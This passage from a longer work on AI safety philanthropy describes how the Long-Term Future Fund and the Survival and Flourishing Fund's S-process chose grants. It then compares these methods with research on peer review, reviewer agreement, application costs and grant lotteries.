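FLI assembled its panel for one competition, and Open Philanthropy hired its reviewers to study one institute. Two other funds set up arrangements they could reuse each round. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, pooled gifts from many donors and let a small committee spend them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has mostly handled Jaan Tallinn's money since 2019. Several recommenders judge its applications, and each can direct part of the money to projects the others would reject.

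### How the Long-Term Future Fund voted

The Long-Term Future Fund was part of EA Funds, which serves donors in effective altruism who prefer to let others choose the grants. In December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund had five managers, all volunteers: Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave, Asya Bergal and Matt Wage, who had earlier helped fund CSER.

In its early years the committee used what the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) described that April as "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion". An unexpected gift of about $715,000 had arrived after the deadline, so the fund reopened applications for another two weeks. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's host charity, made its own checks before paying anyone.

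Voting later became more formal. One manager, called the principal investigator (at NSF, the applicant's title), took charge of each application. The manager read it in detail and often interviewed the applicant, read earlier work, contacted references or asked outside experts, then wrote a short assessment and scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* puts the threshold at 2.0 to 2.5 for most of the fund's history and at 2.9 in August 2023.

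Suppose three managers give a project 5, 2 and 1. The average is about 2.7, so the project would have passed at a threshold of 2.5 and failed at 2.9. Because no score could exceed 5, one manager's enthusiasm wasn't enough to pass a project without some support from colleagues.

Bergal, who chaired the fund, describes its growth in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. In 2020 it received 211 applications and funded 34 of them, or 16 per cent, with about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263, or 30 per cent, with about $9.1 million. The average grant hardly changed, going from about $38,000 to about $35,000. FLI's average award in 2015 was about five times as large.

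### Why the fund paid individuals

Many of these grants went to people with no host institution or to students whose university paid them too little. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), a report on that autumn's grants, lists sums from $3,579 for a study of how long institutions survive to $150,000 for Richard Ngo's doctorate. Ngo wanted to study the analogy between human intelligence and AGI, but he had applied to Cambridge after the usual funding deadline and would have had to wait a year for university money without the grant.

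Deadlines also mattered for Amon Elders, who received $250,000 for a doctorate in computer science. After Brexit, few British scholarships were open to foreign students, and those that were had early deadlines. Gleave, who wrote the report on this grant, was often reluctant to pay for doctorates because good students can usually get money from a university or a supervisor, so those who apply to a small charitable fund may be those other funders have turned down. Elders had five offers of a place but was ineligible for most of the usual money, so it was much less likely that he was applying because other funders had rejected him.

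Gleave also estimated how much more work a student might do with extra money. One anonymous student at Oxford had a stipend of about $21,000 a year and wanted to spend a grant on office equipment, a cleaning service and meals that were quicker to cook. Gleave thought $20,000 a year might buy a student in this position two to eight more hours of productive work a week, or roughly $50 to $200 an hour. He would have been very happy to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time but leaned against paying $200, so whether such a grant was worthwhile could depend on the student.

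Gleave held independent researchers to a higher standard because he thought it was hard to be productive alone. He supported a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, who had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, partly because a researcher at MIRI was informally supervising him for about an hour a week. A university department would normally provide that supervision, so the fund had to check whether independent applicants had found a substitute.

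### What the grant reports disclosed

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants worth $1.65 million. It names nearly all the recipients, with the amount and purpose of each grant. For many grants, it also names the manager responsible and gives that person's reasons and doubts. It identifies the managers who stayed out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, and it sometimes describes the votes. For example, four of six managers gave the maximum score to a $35,000 grant for John Wentworth's research on AI alignment.

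The doubts are the most useful part for a donor. Gleave noted that other researchers had cited Shimi's earlier work only six times. He also warned that David Krueger, whose new laboratory at Cambridge was granted up to $200,000, might use the money to support a student the fund would not have chosen. He still preferred to leave the choice to Krueger, who had to make offers quickly and had good reason to recruit able students. Habryka admitted that he did not fully understand the research of Vanessa Kosoy, who received $100,000 for a mathematical theory of AGI, and had relied on references from MIRI, FHI and elsewhere. Open Philanthropy had faced the same difficulty with MIRI, but had spent far more time and money on it.

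Such detailed reports put some applicants off. The fund showed every report to the recipient before publication, and sometimes passed applicants on to private donors who published nothing. In 2020 it made its first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, to a doctoral student. All the managers agreed to the grant. Because donors could not check the choice themselves, the managers also asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no connection to the fund, for a second opinion. Shah thought the grant was clearly good enough.

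The reports could not show donors which applications the fund had rejected, so managers later wrote invented examples based on real applications. The Long-Term Future Fund published a list of such examples, representing grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, so that donors could see roughly what additional donations would fund. Donors could judge the fund's choices better from this list than from a list of successful applications, but they had to trust that the invented examples were typical.

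### Why the fund closed

In the summer of 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided to step down and close it. According to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Caleb Parikh, its last head, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders were now making many similar grants and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. The fund had always preferred part-time grant evaluators who spent most of their time on research or running organisations, and such people are hard to keep.

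Parikh also found that some of the most exciting grants caused the most legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that hosted the fund. These included grants to individuals, to companies, and for work close to politics. They took up a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh had begun to consider the charity's difficulties when choosing projects. Although the fund paid people outside institutions, it still faced institutional limits because it needed a host itself.

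About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects. Another $0.9 million or so is a starting grant for the Transformative AI Fund, a successor with full-time staff. The new fund expects most of its grants to be below $150,000 and argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a trial project happens.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not take a vote. It uses a method called the S-process, which Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Habryka developed. The "S" stands for simulation. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, a round normally has six recommenders, and the donors always have the last word. The steps are as follows:

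1. Each recommender states how much every further dollar to an applicant would be worth. The value usually falls as the applicant receives more.
2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their figures.
3. The donor states in the same way how much it is worth to let each recommender direct further dollars.
4. The software lets simulated versions of the recommenders spend the donor's money in turn. At each turn, a recommender gives a small sum to whichever applicant that person now values most.
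5. The donor looks at the result, makes any final changes and pays the grants.

Recommenders and donors can run the simulation repeatedly during a round. A recommender can see what would happen if the donor trusted somebody else more, and a donor can see which grants depend on one person's opinion.

An invented case shows how taking turns differs from averaging. A donor trusts two recommenders, A and B, equally and has enough money for two grants of $100,000. They value the possible grants like this:

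| | First grant to X | Second grant to X | First grant to Y | First grant to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommender B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Average | 6.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

If recommenders A and B take turns, A funds X and B funds Z, whoever goes first. If the donor averages the values they assign, X and Y get funded. Y is neither recommender's favourite, but both think it is fairly good, whereas A thinks Z is worthless. Taking turns therefore helps a project that one recommender strongly backs.

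Taking turns selects X and Z, which the recommenders value at a combined 22, less than the 24 for X and Y. A donor who thinks both recommenders are about equally right about everything should prefer to average their values. Taking turns makes more sense if the donor thinks each recommender knows something the other does not, or that the best projects are likely to look bad to most people at first.

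The example also shows why the recommenders value each further sum separately. A second grant to X is worth less than the first, so the money spreads to other projects. If it were worth as much, averaging would give all $200,000 to X. If there were a third grant to make, A would choose Y, which A values at 6, over a second grant to X, which A values at 4.

A recommender could try to exploit the turns. Suppose B valued X at 10 instead of 3, and A went first. If A were honest, A would pay for X and B would pay for Z. But A could pretend to care little about X and pay for Y, leaving B to pay for X, so that both of A's favourites received money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, accepts that people can game the method to some extent, but thinks they cannot do it without others noticing. His opinion is informed by taking part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process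 four times, but he also strongly supports the method.

### A round from the inside

According to one recommender in the second round of 2021, which distributed $9.6 million, Tallinn picked candidates he thought would be good judges, then used a few rules of thumb and some randomness to choose the final group. He wanted a variety of views and a mix of new and experienced people.

At the first meeting, the recommenders dealt with conflicts of interest and decided who would look into which organisations. They then made a first estimate for every application. At the second meeting, they voted on which discussions would be most valuable, using software that showed where they disagreed. An optional meeting followed, then a final one, after which they could no longer change their figures. Between meetings they read, did research and talked to applicants. One recommender thought this was a lot of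 time, but still far too little for the amount of money involved.

To describe an applicant's value, a recommender entered three things: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. By default the curve was a straight line. On a straight line, an applicant receives

amount = M × (1 − T ÷ V)

where V is the value of the first dollar, M is the amount beyond which more money is useless, and T is the value at which the recommender's budget runs out. If T is half of V, the applicant gets half of M. An organisation that could use $200,000 well would receive only $100,000. If it could also describe some use for another $200,000, it would receive the full $200,000. Recommenders could bend the curve to correct for this, but they did so only partly, and applicants did better by asking for a lot. The fund planned to let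 recommenders draw any curve that kept falling.

The software also included an imaginary applicant called "hold", which let recommenders save money for later rounds. One recommender thought that anyone given the whole $9.6 million would have returned a substantial part of it, but as a group they spent nearly everything, because each knew of projects that the others did not value. It was mostly enough for an applicant to persuade one recommender that a grant was better than doing nothing, even if no recommender was passionate about it.

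This weakens the usual argument for the method. In the example, Z wins because B values it very highly and there are only two grants to make. When there is plenty of money, a project can win with only one lukewarm supporter.

### When an enthusiast is wrong

If B has misjudged Z, the donor loses $100,000 on a project that A had recognised as worthless. Harmful projects are a greater danger. Suppose A thought Z would do damage and valued it at −10. The average valuation would be −0.5, so a donor who used the average would not fund Z, but B could still fund it on its turn. This is more likely in a larger group, because only one member has to make the mistake.

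The method has several safeguards against a recommender who overrates a project. Another recommender can use the meetings to explain what is wrong with the project, and the first may lower their figure. Because each further dollar to a project is worth less, an enthusiast will usually stop before giving it everything. The donor can also trust that recommender less, or cancel the grant at the end.

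Discussion works better when a recommender other than the project's supporter has looked at the project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires recommenders only to skim each eligible application, because they don't have time to evaluate them all. The donor's final check is likely to catch a bad project that someone has publicly criticized, but less likely to catch one that only its supporter has examined.

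### Speculation grants

A round takes about six to eight months, which is too long for some applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore gives people called speculators budgets for faster grants, which each can approve alone. A grant can arrive within a week of the request, though the fund sets no time limit. The first speculators had about $4 million between them, and the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warned that their choices might not match the fund's long-term aims. By February 2025 there were about 40 speculators with about $20 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. Yudkowsky and Soares are among them. The FTX Future Fund had a similar system in 2022, with budgets for individual "regrantors".

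The next S-process round then judges each speculator's choices and changes that person's budget:

new budget = old budget − grant + (assessed value × multiplier)

In the fund's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for an organisation. The recommenders later enter their values, leaving out Alice's own if she is one of them. The software calculates that the grant is worth as much as $33,000 spent at the value of the round's most valuable dollar. Tallinn decides how much to add to the speculators' budgets in total, which in this case gives a multiplier of 3. Alice therefore receives $99,000 of new budget, which brings her remaining $150,000 to $249,000. She can use this money only to recommend further grants.

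This is one of the few arrangements in the field in which judges face consequences for their earlier decisions. But it measures whether the recommenders agreed with Alice, not whether the project succeeded, so a speculator who wants a bigger budget has an incentive to predict what the next group of recommenders will like. The test is also mild when the programme is growing. With a multiplier of 3, Alice's budget shrinks only if the grant is worth less than a third as much per dollar as the best one in the round.

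The applicant keeps the speculation grant whatever the recommenders decide. If they recommend a larger amount, the applicant also receives the difference. In 2025 speculators gave organisations $590,000 more than the recommenders thought they should have, and most of the excess went to four of them. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had received $433,911, and the later recommendation was $289,000. The excess was a small cost for faster funding, at less than 2 per cent of the round's total.

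Speculators also control entry to the main process. An application is guaranteed a place in a round only if a speculator has approved a grant for it, and more than 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. Recommenders can add other applications but rarely do. A project therefore usually needs the support of one of about 40 speculators to enter a round, and it then needs a recommender's support to win more money.

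### The 2025 round and its three tracks

The fund has grown a great deal. This table adds up the rounds in each year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, with the 2025 total from the later results:

| Year | Estimate before the rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | $1–2 million | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $3.3–4.5 million | $5.4 million |
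| 2021 | $17–22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $6–19 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |

The figure for 2023 includes $9.6 million that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised for Tallinn. The totals add up to about $146 million, close to the $150 million for more than 300 projects that Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reports. The fund reached or passed the top of its estimate in every year except 2021. Tallinn can give more after seeing what the recommenders find, whereas an expert panel with a fixed budget has to stop when the money runs out.

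In 2024 and 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had a main track and two specialised ones. The Freedom Track focuses on ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track on ways to use AI to help people with little power. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that twelve recommenders took part in 2025, nine of whom agreed to be named. Those named included Soares and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the Main Track and Mowshowitz on the Freedom Track.

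| Source of the recommendation | Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | No estimate | $3.58 million |

The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated extra judge whose values are the average of everyone else's. It adds some averaging to a method in which judges take turns. In the invented example, if A and B had already funded X and Z, the simulated judge would choose Y.

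The real results contain both kinds of project. MIRI was recommended for $1,607,000, with $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated judge. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, was recommended for $919,000, including $676,000 from the simulated judge. A judge has less reason to fund a project that someone else has already funded, so these figures don't measure how popular each organisation was. But about a third of the 88 projects on the published list had support from only one of the four sources, so many grants depended on a small part of the group.

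The three Freedom Track recommenders directed nearly as much money as the six on the Main Track. They could fund any eligible project, and only about $11.8 million of the whole round went to applications aimed at freedom, most of which were also aimed at fairness. The track labels were therefore a poor guide to where the money went, and Tallinn's trust in particular people probably mattered more.

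About $9.7 million of the recommendations were matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute. The software gave applicants who accepted this condition a better evaluation because it counted the outside money they would have to raise. The pledges are meant to make organisations less dependent on him, but an applicant whose supporters would have given anyway gets the better evaluation without bringing in additional money. Tallinn had also sponsored the Singularity Institute's matching campaign in the winter of 2010.

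Recommenders also found more projects than Tallinn wanted to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the additional projects for other donors, who can use the recommenders' work for free.

### The 2026 rounds

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks and their twelve recommenders, and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million for each of the two specialised tracks and three new rounds, for a total of $20 million to $40 million.

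The new rounds have their own recommenders who know the subject, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked the public to suggest candidates. Recommenders may also encourage people to apply. Liron Shapira, a Main Track recommender, did this in Shapira (2026), *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, which also explained Tallinn's priorities. These priorities range from certifying large data centres and creating a global off switch for AI to improving people's collective intelligence.

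Companies and nonprofits could apply, but individuals needed a charity that had agreed to receive the money for them. This rule spared the fund some of the legal work that had burdened the Long-Term Future Fund. It also made it harder for someone with an idea but no organisation to get a first small grant.

By November 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had listed 115 recommendations for the year, worth about $63 million. Tallinn's share was $25.1 million, plus $9.0 million in matching pledges. The other $29.0 million came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune also funds Good Ventures. The two donors often supported the same organisation in very different amounts. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, was recommended for $3,011,000 from Moskovitz's money and $178,000 from Tallinn's, plus a matching pledge of $493,000.

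In 2026, Habryka also started Lightcone Commons, a platform that opens the S-process to more donors. Each donor chooses how much to trust each evaluator. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $100,000 grant, a donor with $15 million in the round would pay $75,000 and one with $5 million would pay $25,000. Individuals can apply without a host charity. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's last $2.8 million is to pass through the platform.

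Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, with recommendations due by about 23 October. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) says the platform aims for four rounds a year and a shorter application than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. The platform keeps 3 per cent of the money, and evaluators receive 2 per cent of what they direct, or about $400,000 in a $20 million round. The evaluators' fee may attract people who could not otherwise spare the time, but it gives them a reason to recommend grants even when waiting would be better.

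## How these methods compare with conventional peer review

The S-process lets one recommender fund a project that the others reject, while a conventional panel usually needs wider agreement. Which approach is better depends partly on how often experts agree about proposals and how well their scores predict later results. Most research on these questions has looked at large public agencies, especially the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. The results apply only indirectly to a field like Friendly AI, which had few qualified judges and no settled methods.

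The evidence on grant peer review is thin even for medicine. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, which reports a trial of feedback for reviewers, quotes a systematic review that found "little empirical evidence on the effects of grant-giving peer review".

### How often reviewers agree

In the best-known test of peer review, from 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon took 150 recent NSF proposals, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of which NSF had funded. They sent the proposals to new reviewers and ranked them again by average rating. A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, which the researchers counted as a reversal of NSF's decision. Random ratings would have moved half of the proposals, so a quarter is midway between chance and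 perfect agreement. The researchers concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about equally on its merits and on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this was an exaggeration. NSF's officials had not made any new decisions, and when they did make decisions they also read the reviewers' comments. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.66, which Harnad considered respectable for groups of about four reviewers. Larger groups would have agreed more, because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average. A standard formula shows by how much:

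reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer's score and k is the number of reviewers. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. It is 0 if the scores are pure noise and 1 if reviewers always agree. If a group of four has a reliability of 0.63, a group of eight should reach about 0.77.

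More recent figures are lower. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) uses an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. It estimates that three reviewers, the usual number at NIH, give a reliability of 0.2 for a proposal's overall merit, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12. By the formula, a single reviewer's reliability is about 0.08.

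Twelve reviewers per proposal would be impractical for most funders and impossible for a small field. FLI had 16 reviewers for about 300 first-round applications in 2015. If 12 of them had read each application, each reviewer would have had to read 225.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess the same 25 applications under NIH's procedures. They found no agreement among the reviewers about quality, in either the scores or the written comments, or about how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

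This sounds worse than it is, because the applications were all fairly good. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH had funded all of them, some immediately and the others after revision. The proposals in the larger experiment had a similar history. Reviewers may be able to recognise a hopeless proposal even if they can't rank good ones. Anyone could apply to FLI's first round, so the proposals probably varied more in quality, and its reviewers may have agreed more than NIH's did.

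*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* supports this distinction. Pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application was good enough to fund in 81 to 82 per cent of cases for weaker applications, but in only 33 to 35 per cent for the best ones. Part of the gap arises because two reviewers will often agree by chance that an application falls short if few applications receive top scores. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often than other pairs.

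Discussion increases agreement within a review panel but not between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes four panels that met to discuss overlapping sets of applications. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before the meetings. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, because members had moved towards their own panel's opinion, which differed from panel to panel. So even if FLI's panel reached a consensus in June 2015, another panel might have chosen quite different proposals.

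*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study and draws on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The researchers fixed their questions and methods before analysing the data. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging scores across the number of reviewers each funder used raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

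Two of their findings matter for a field with few judges. Reviewers who were consistently harsh or lenient accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so training or replacing them would help little. Specialists also disagreed roughly 15 per cent more than other reviewers, although the researchers had predicted less disagreement. Specialists may notice more points on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Either way, the mixed opinions about MIRI's work in 2016 were not unusual, and do not by themselves show that the reviewers were incompetent or that the subject was nonsense.

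Reviewer disagreement is not a problem for every funder. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found that reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie programme, which supports researchers' training and careers, agreed closely even before they discussed proposals. Pina and colleagues thought the high quality of the proposals might partly explain this.

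Reviewers can also agree without judging well. NIH's reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they all counted publications and previous grants. Forscher and colleagues point out that such shortcuts can be reliable without being valid. Judges in AI safety might agree for a similar reason if they have read the same forums and worked at the same organisations. AI safety funders may learn more from judges who think differently from one another, even if their scores look less reliable.

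### Whether scores predict results

NIH's scores do partly predict how research turns out. Among more than 137,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, those with scores about ten percentile points worse had 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents. These figures compare grants from the same review committee in the same year, and allow for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. Reviewers therefore noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs alone would not have shown.

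The scores were most informative about which grants would produce highly cited papers. Grants scored ten points worse produced about 19 per cent fewer papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. This is evidence against the common complaint that panels cannot recognise outstanding work, but it covers only proposals that NIH funded, and nobody knows what the rejected ones would have produced with the same money.

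Yet scores are poor predictors of how productive a particular grant will be. Among grants in the best 20 percentiles, where most funding decisions now fall, the score accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. This is compatible with a 15 per cent difference in average citations because grants vary so widely. The median grant led to 116 citations, while the mean was 291, with a standard deviation of 574.

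A funder that makes thousands of awards can benefit from a small advantage of this kind. But a simple comparison of two funding methods would need roughly 2,700 grants under each to detect a 15 per cent difference in citations with reasonable confidence. FLI made 37 awards in 2015, and the Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 in total. The field has therefore made too few grants to show whether one method selects moderately better projects than another, even if citations were the right measure.

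Citations are a poor measure of how much a paper reduces existential risk. Biologists cite work that helps them, so citations in biology are at least a rough guide to how useful a paper is, but a widely cited paper on AI safety may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

NIH officials occasionally fund an application despite a poor score. About 1 per cent of the grants had scores below the middle of the range, and those grants did better than expected from their scores. This is some evidence for letting one well-informed person overrule a committee, as the S-process does. But the officials rarely used this power, and they had the committee's reviews. The case is weaker for a recommender who supports a project that nobody else has examined.

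### Novel proposals and nearby experts

Supporters of private funding often argued that reviewers dislike new ideas. The best evidence comes from a grant competition at an American medical school. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals to evaluate. Neither applicants nor evaluators knew the others' names.

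Novelty raised a proposal's score up to a point, but evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. The researchers could not vary novelty separately from everything else in a proposal, so they could not rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average. Most new ideas fail, so a lower score may accurately reflect an idea's chance of success even when the idea is worth funding because its success would matter so much.

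Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality, with a difference of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale between the closest and most distant subjects. Replacing the ordinary scores with those of the closest experts would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places out of 150. Boudreau and colleagues think experts saw more of the flaws, since the pattern did not fit evaluators protecting their own interests. They also think the experts' ranking was more meaningful than the average opinion of a larger, less expert group, particularly for the best proposals. If so, adding reviewers does not always improve the evaluation.

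These results partly support the people who doubted, around 2000, that academic reviewers would fund Friendly AI, then a very novel subject. They do not show that a private funder's recommenders or programme staff would be more open-minded, and they too will find some ideas too strange. In principle, the S-process is better suited to funding novel work, but nobody has measured whether it funds more of it.

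The harshness towards nearby research is harder to apply to AI safety, because the evaluators at the medical school did not know whose work they were reading. In a small field, judges often know the applicants and can frequently guess who wrote a proposal even if the funder removes the name. The finding suggests that AI safety researchers might be tough on proposals in their own area, but it is less reassuring about favouritism when they can identify the applicant.

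### Long and flexible grants

The strongest evidence for a practice common among private donors is about the terms of their grants. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit that supports biologists at universities. HHMI chooses people instead of projects. It typically appoints them for five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets them change direction. If it ends an appointment, the researcher gets two more years of funding while looking for another funder. NIH's standard grant lasted three to five years and paid for a defined project.

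The three economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with a group drawn from 393 winners of early-career prizes, who mostly depended on NIH. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists. On their preferred estimate, HHMI's support increased a scientist's publications by 39 per cent and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier work, as one would expect of people taking more risks.

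HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so some of the difference may come from talent or promise that the economists could not observe. HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of freedom from that of money. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and questions whether the model would work beyond a small elite.

The paper opens with a case that shows why freedom might help. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a biologist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH funded the application anyway, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project. It worked, NIH renewed the grant, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. A funder that enforced its earmarks more strictly would have prevented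 the discovery. But the case doesn't show how often such freedom helps, because scientists who ignore good advice and fail are rarely written about.

HHMI's results support patient funding of existential risk researchers who have already done excellent work, but they are weaker evidence for giving beginners the same freedom. HHMI looked for scientists who had published an important paper without their mentor and had shown they could run a laboratory. The Singularity Institute's visiting fellows had usually done neither, and unproven researchers may need the supervision that Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's newer staff lacked.

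HHMI also checked the results. Its first review was lenient, but the second depended much more on performance, and each ended with the scientist defending the work before eminent outsiders. Open Philanthropy simply renewed its general support for MIRI in 2020, which is different from making a long grant with a demanding review at the end.

### What applications cost

Applying for grants takes a lot of time. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists in the United States. An average proposal took its lead investigator 116 hours, very close to NSF's estimate of 120, and took other investigators another 55. Applicants who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win, although those who wrote more proposals received more money.

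Australian figures are higher. Herbert and colleagues surveyed researchers who had applied to the country's medical research council in March 2012, and received 285 completed surveys. *Can't We Do Better?* reports their estimate that a new proposal took 38 days and a resubmission 28. They put the cost of applicants' time at 14 per cent of the money awarded.

A new British estimate is similar. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, looked at four schemes run by two public research councils. Each application cost about £24,445 in the time of applicants, reviewers and panel members, or 3 per cent of the sum it asked for. But fewer than one in four succeeded, and the funder's money also has to justify the time spent on the failures:

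cost per pound awarded = (cost of an application ÷ amount requested) ÷ success rate

With an average request of £849,030 and a success rate of 23 per cent, the application process cost about 13 pence for each pound awarded. Applicants bore 89 per cent of that cost. The estimate is rough because only 11 per cent of the people invited answered the surveys, and those who felt strongly about the burden may have been more likely to reply. Most applicants said they gained something besides money, such as new collaborators or clearer ideas.

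The formula shows why a low success rate is expensive. If the British councils had funded only 12 per cent of applications, the share FLI funded in 2015, the cost would have been about 24 pence per pound. FLI avoided much of this cost by asking for a short proposal first, and three quarters of its applicants had to write nothing more. Nobody measured how long applicants spent on these short proposals, so the size of the saving is unknown.

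Short proposals don't require a private donor either. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes a scheme that the Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation ran for four rounds in 2012 and 2013. Applicants spent about seven days on a proposal and had a decision six to eight weeks after submission. But only 6 of 74 eligible applications were funded in the first round, so applicants together spent roughly 84 days on proposals for every grant awarded, and the median budget was only about AU$70,000. A simple form saves less time overall if it attracts many more applicants than the funder can support.

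### Choosing at random

If reviewers can reject weak proposals but cannot rank good ones, a funder could reject the weak ones and choose among the rest by lottery. *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says that Pier and the other researchers recommended a system of this kind. Forscher and colleagues add that, in simulations, a lottery sometimes speeds up discovery by funding work that reviewers would have overlooked. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how well reviewers can judge proposals.

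A few funders have tried awarding grants by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the British Academy began a trial with its small research grants in 2022. Such trials can show fairly quickly whether a lottery saves time or attracts different applicants. They will take far longer to show whether it leads to better research, because the results of individual grants vary so much, which also makes other funding methods hard to compare.

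A partial lottery would have some advantages for a small field. Once the panel had decided which proposals were acceptable, its friends would have no better chance of funding than strangers. The funder could also learn what its grants had achieved by later comparing the winners with the acceptable applicants who lost the draw, since the two groups would differ only by luck. This would test counterfactual impact better than asking applicants what they would have done without the money.

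A lottery suits FLI's competition better than the S-process. FLI had about 75 finalists and funded half of them, so it could have drawn lots for the last few awards. In the S-process, Tallinn's recommenders compare an established organisation that wants millions with a new one that wants $50,000, and a lottery wouldn't help them decide how much each should receive. A lottery is also risky if some projects could do serious harm, unless the judges can reliably exclude those first.

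### Indirect costs and the 15 per cent cap

Limits on overhead like FLI's have become a public issue in the United States, where the government has tried to impose a similar one. In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay all universities 15 per cent for indirect costs, on existing grants as well as new ones. It had spent about $9 billion of $35 billion on indirect costs in the 2023 fiscal year. Universities' rates varied widely, and one with a 60 per cent rate would have lost three quarters of its overhead payments.

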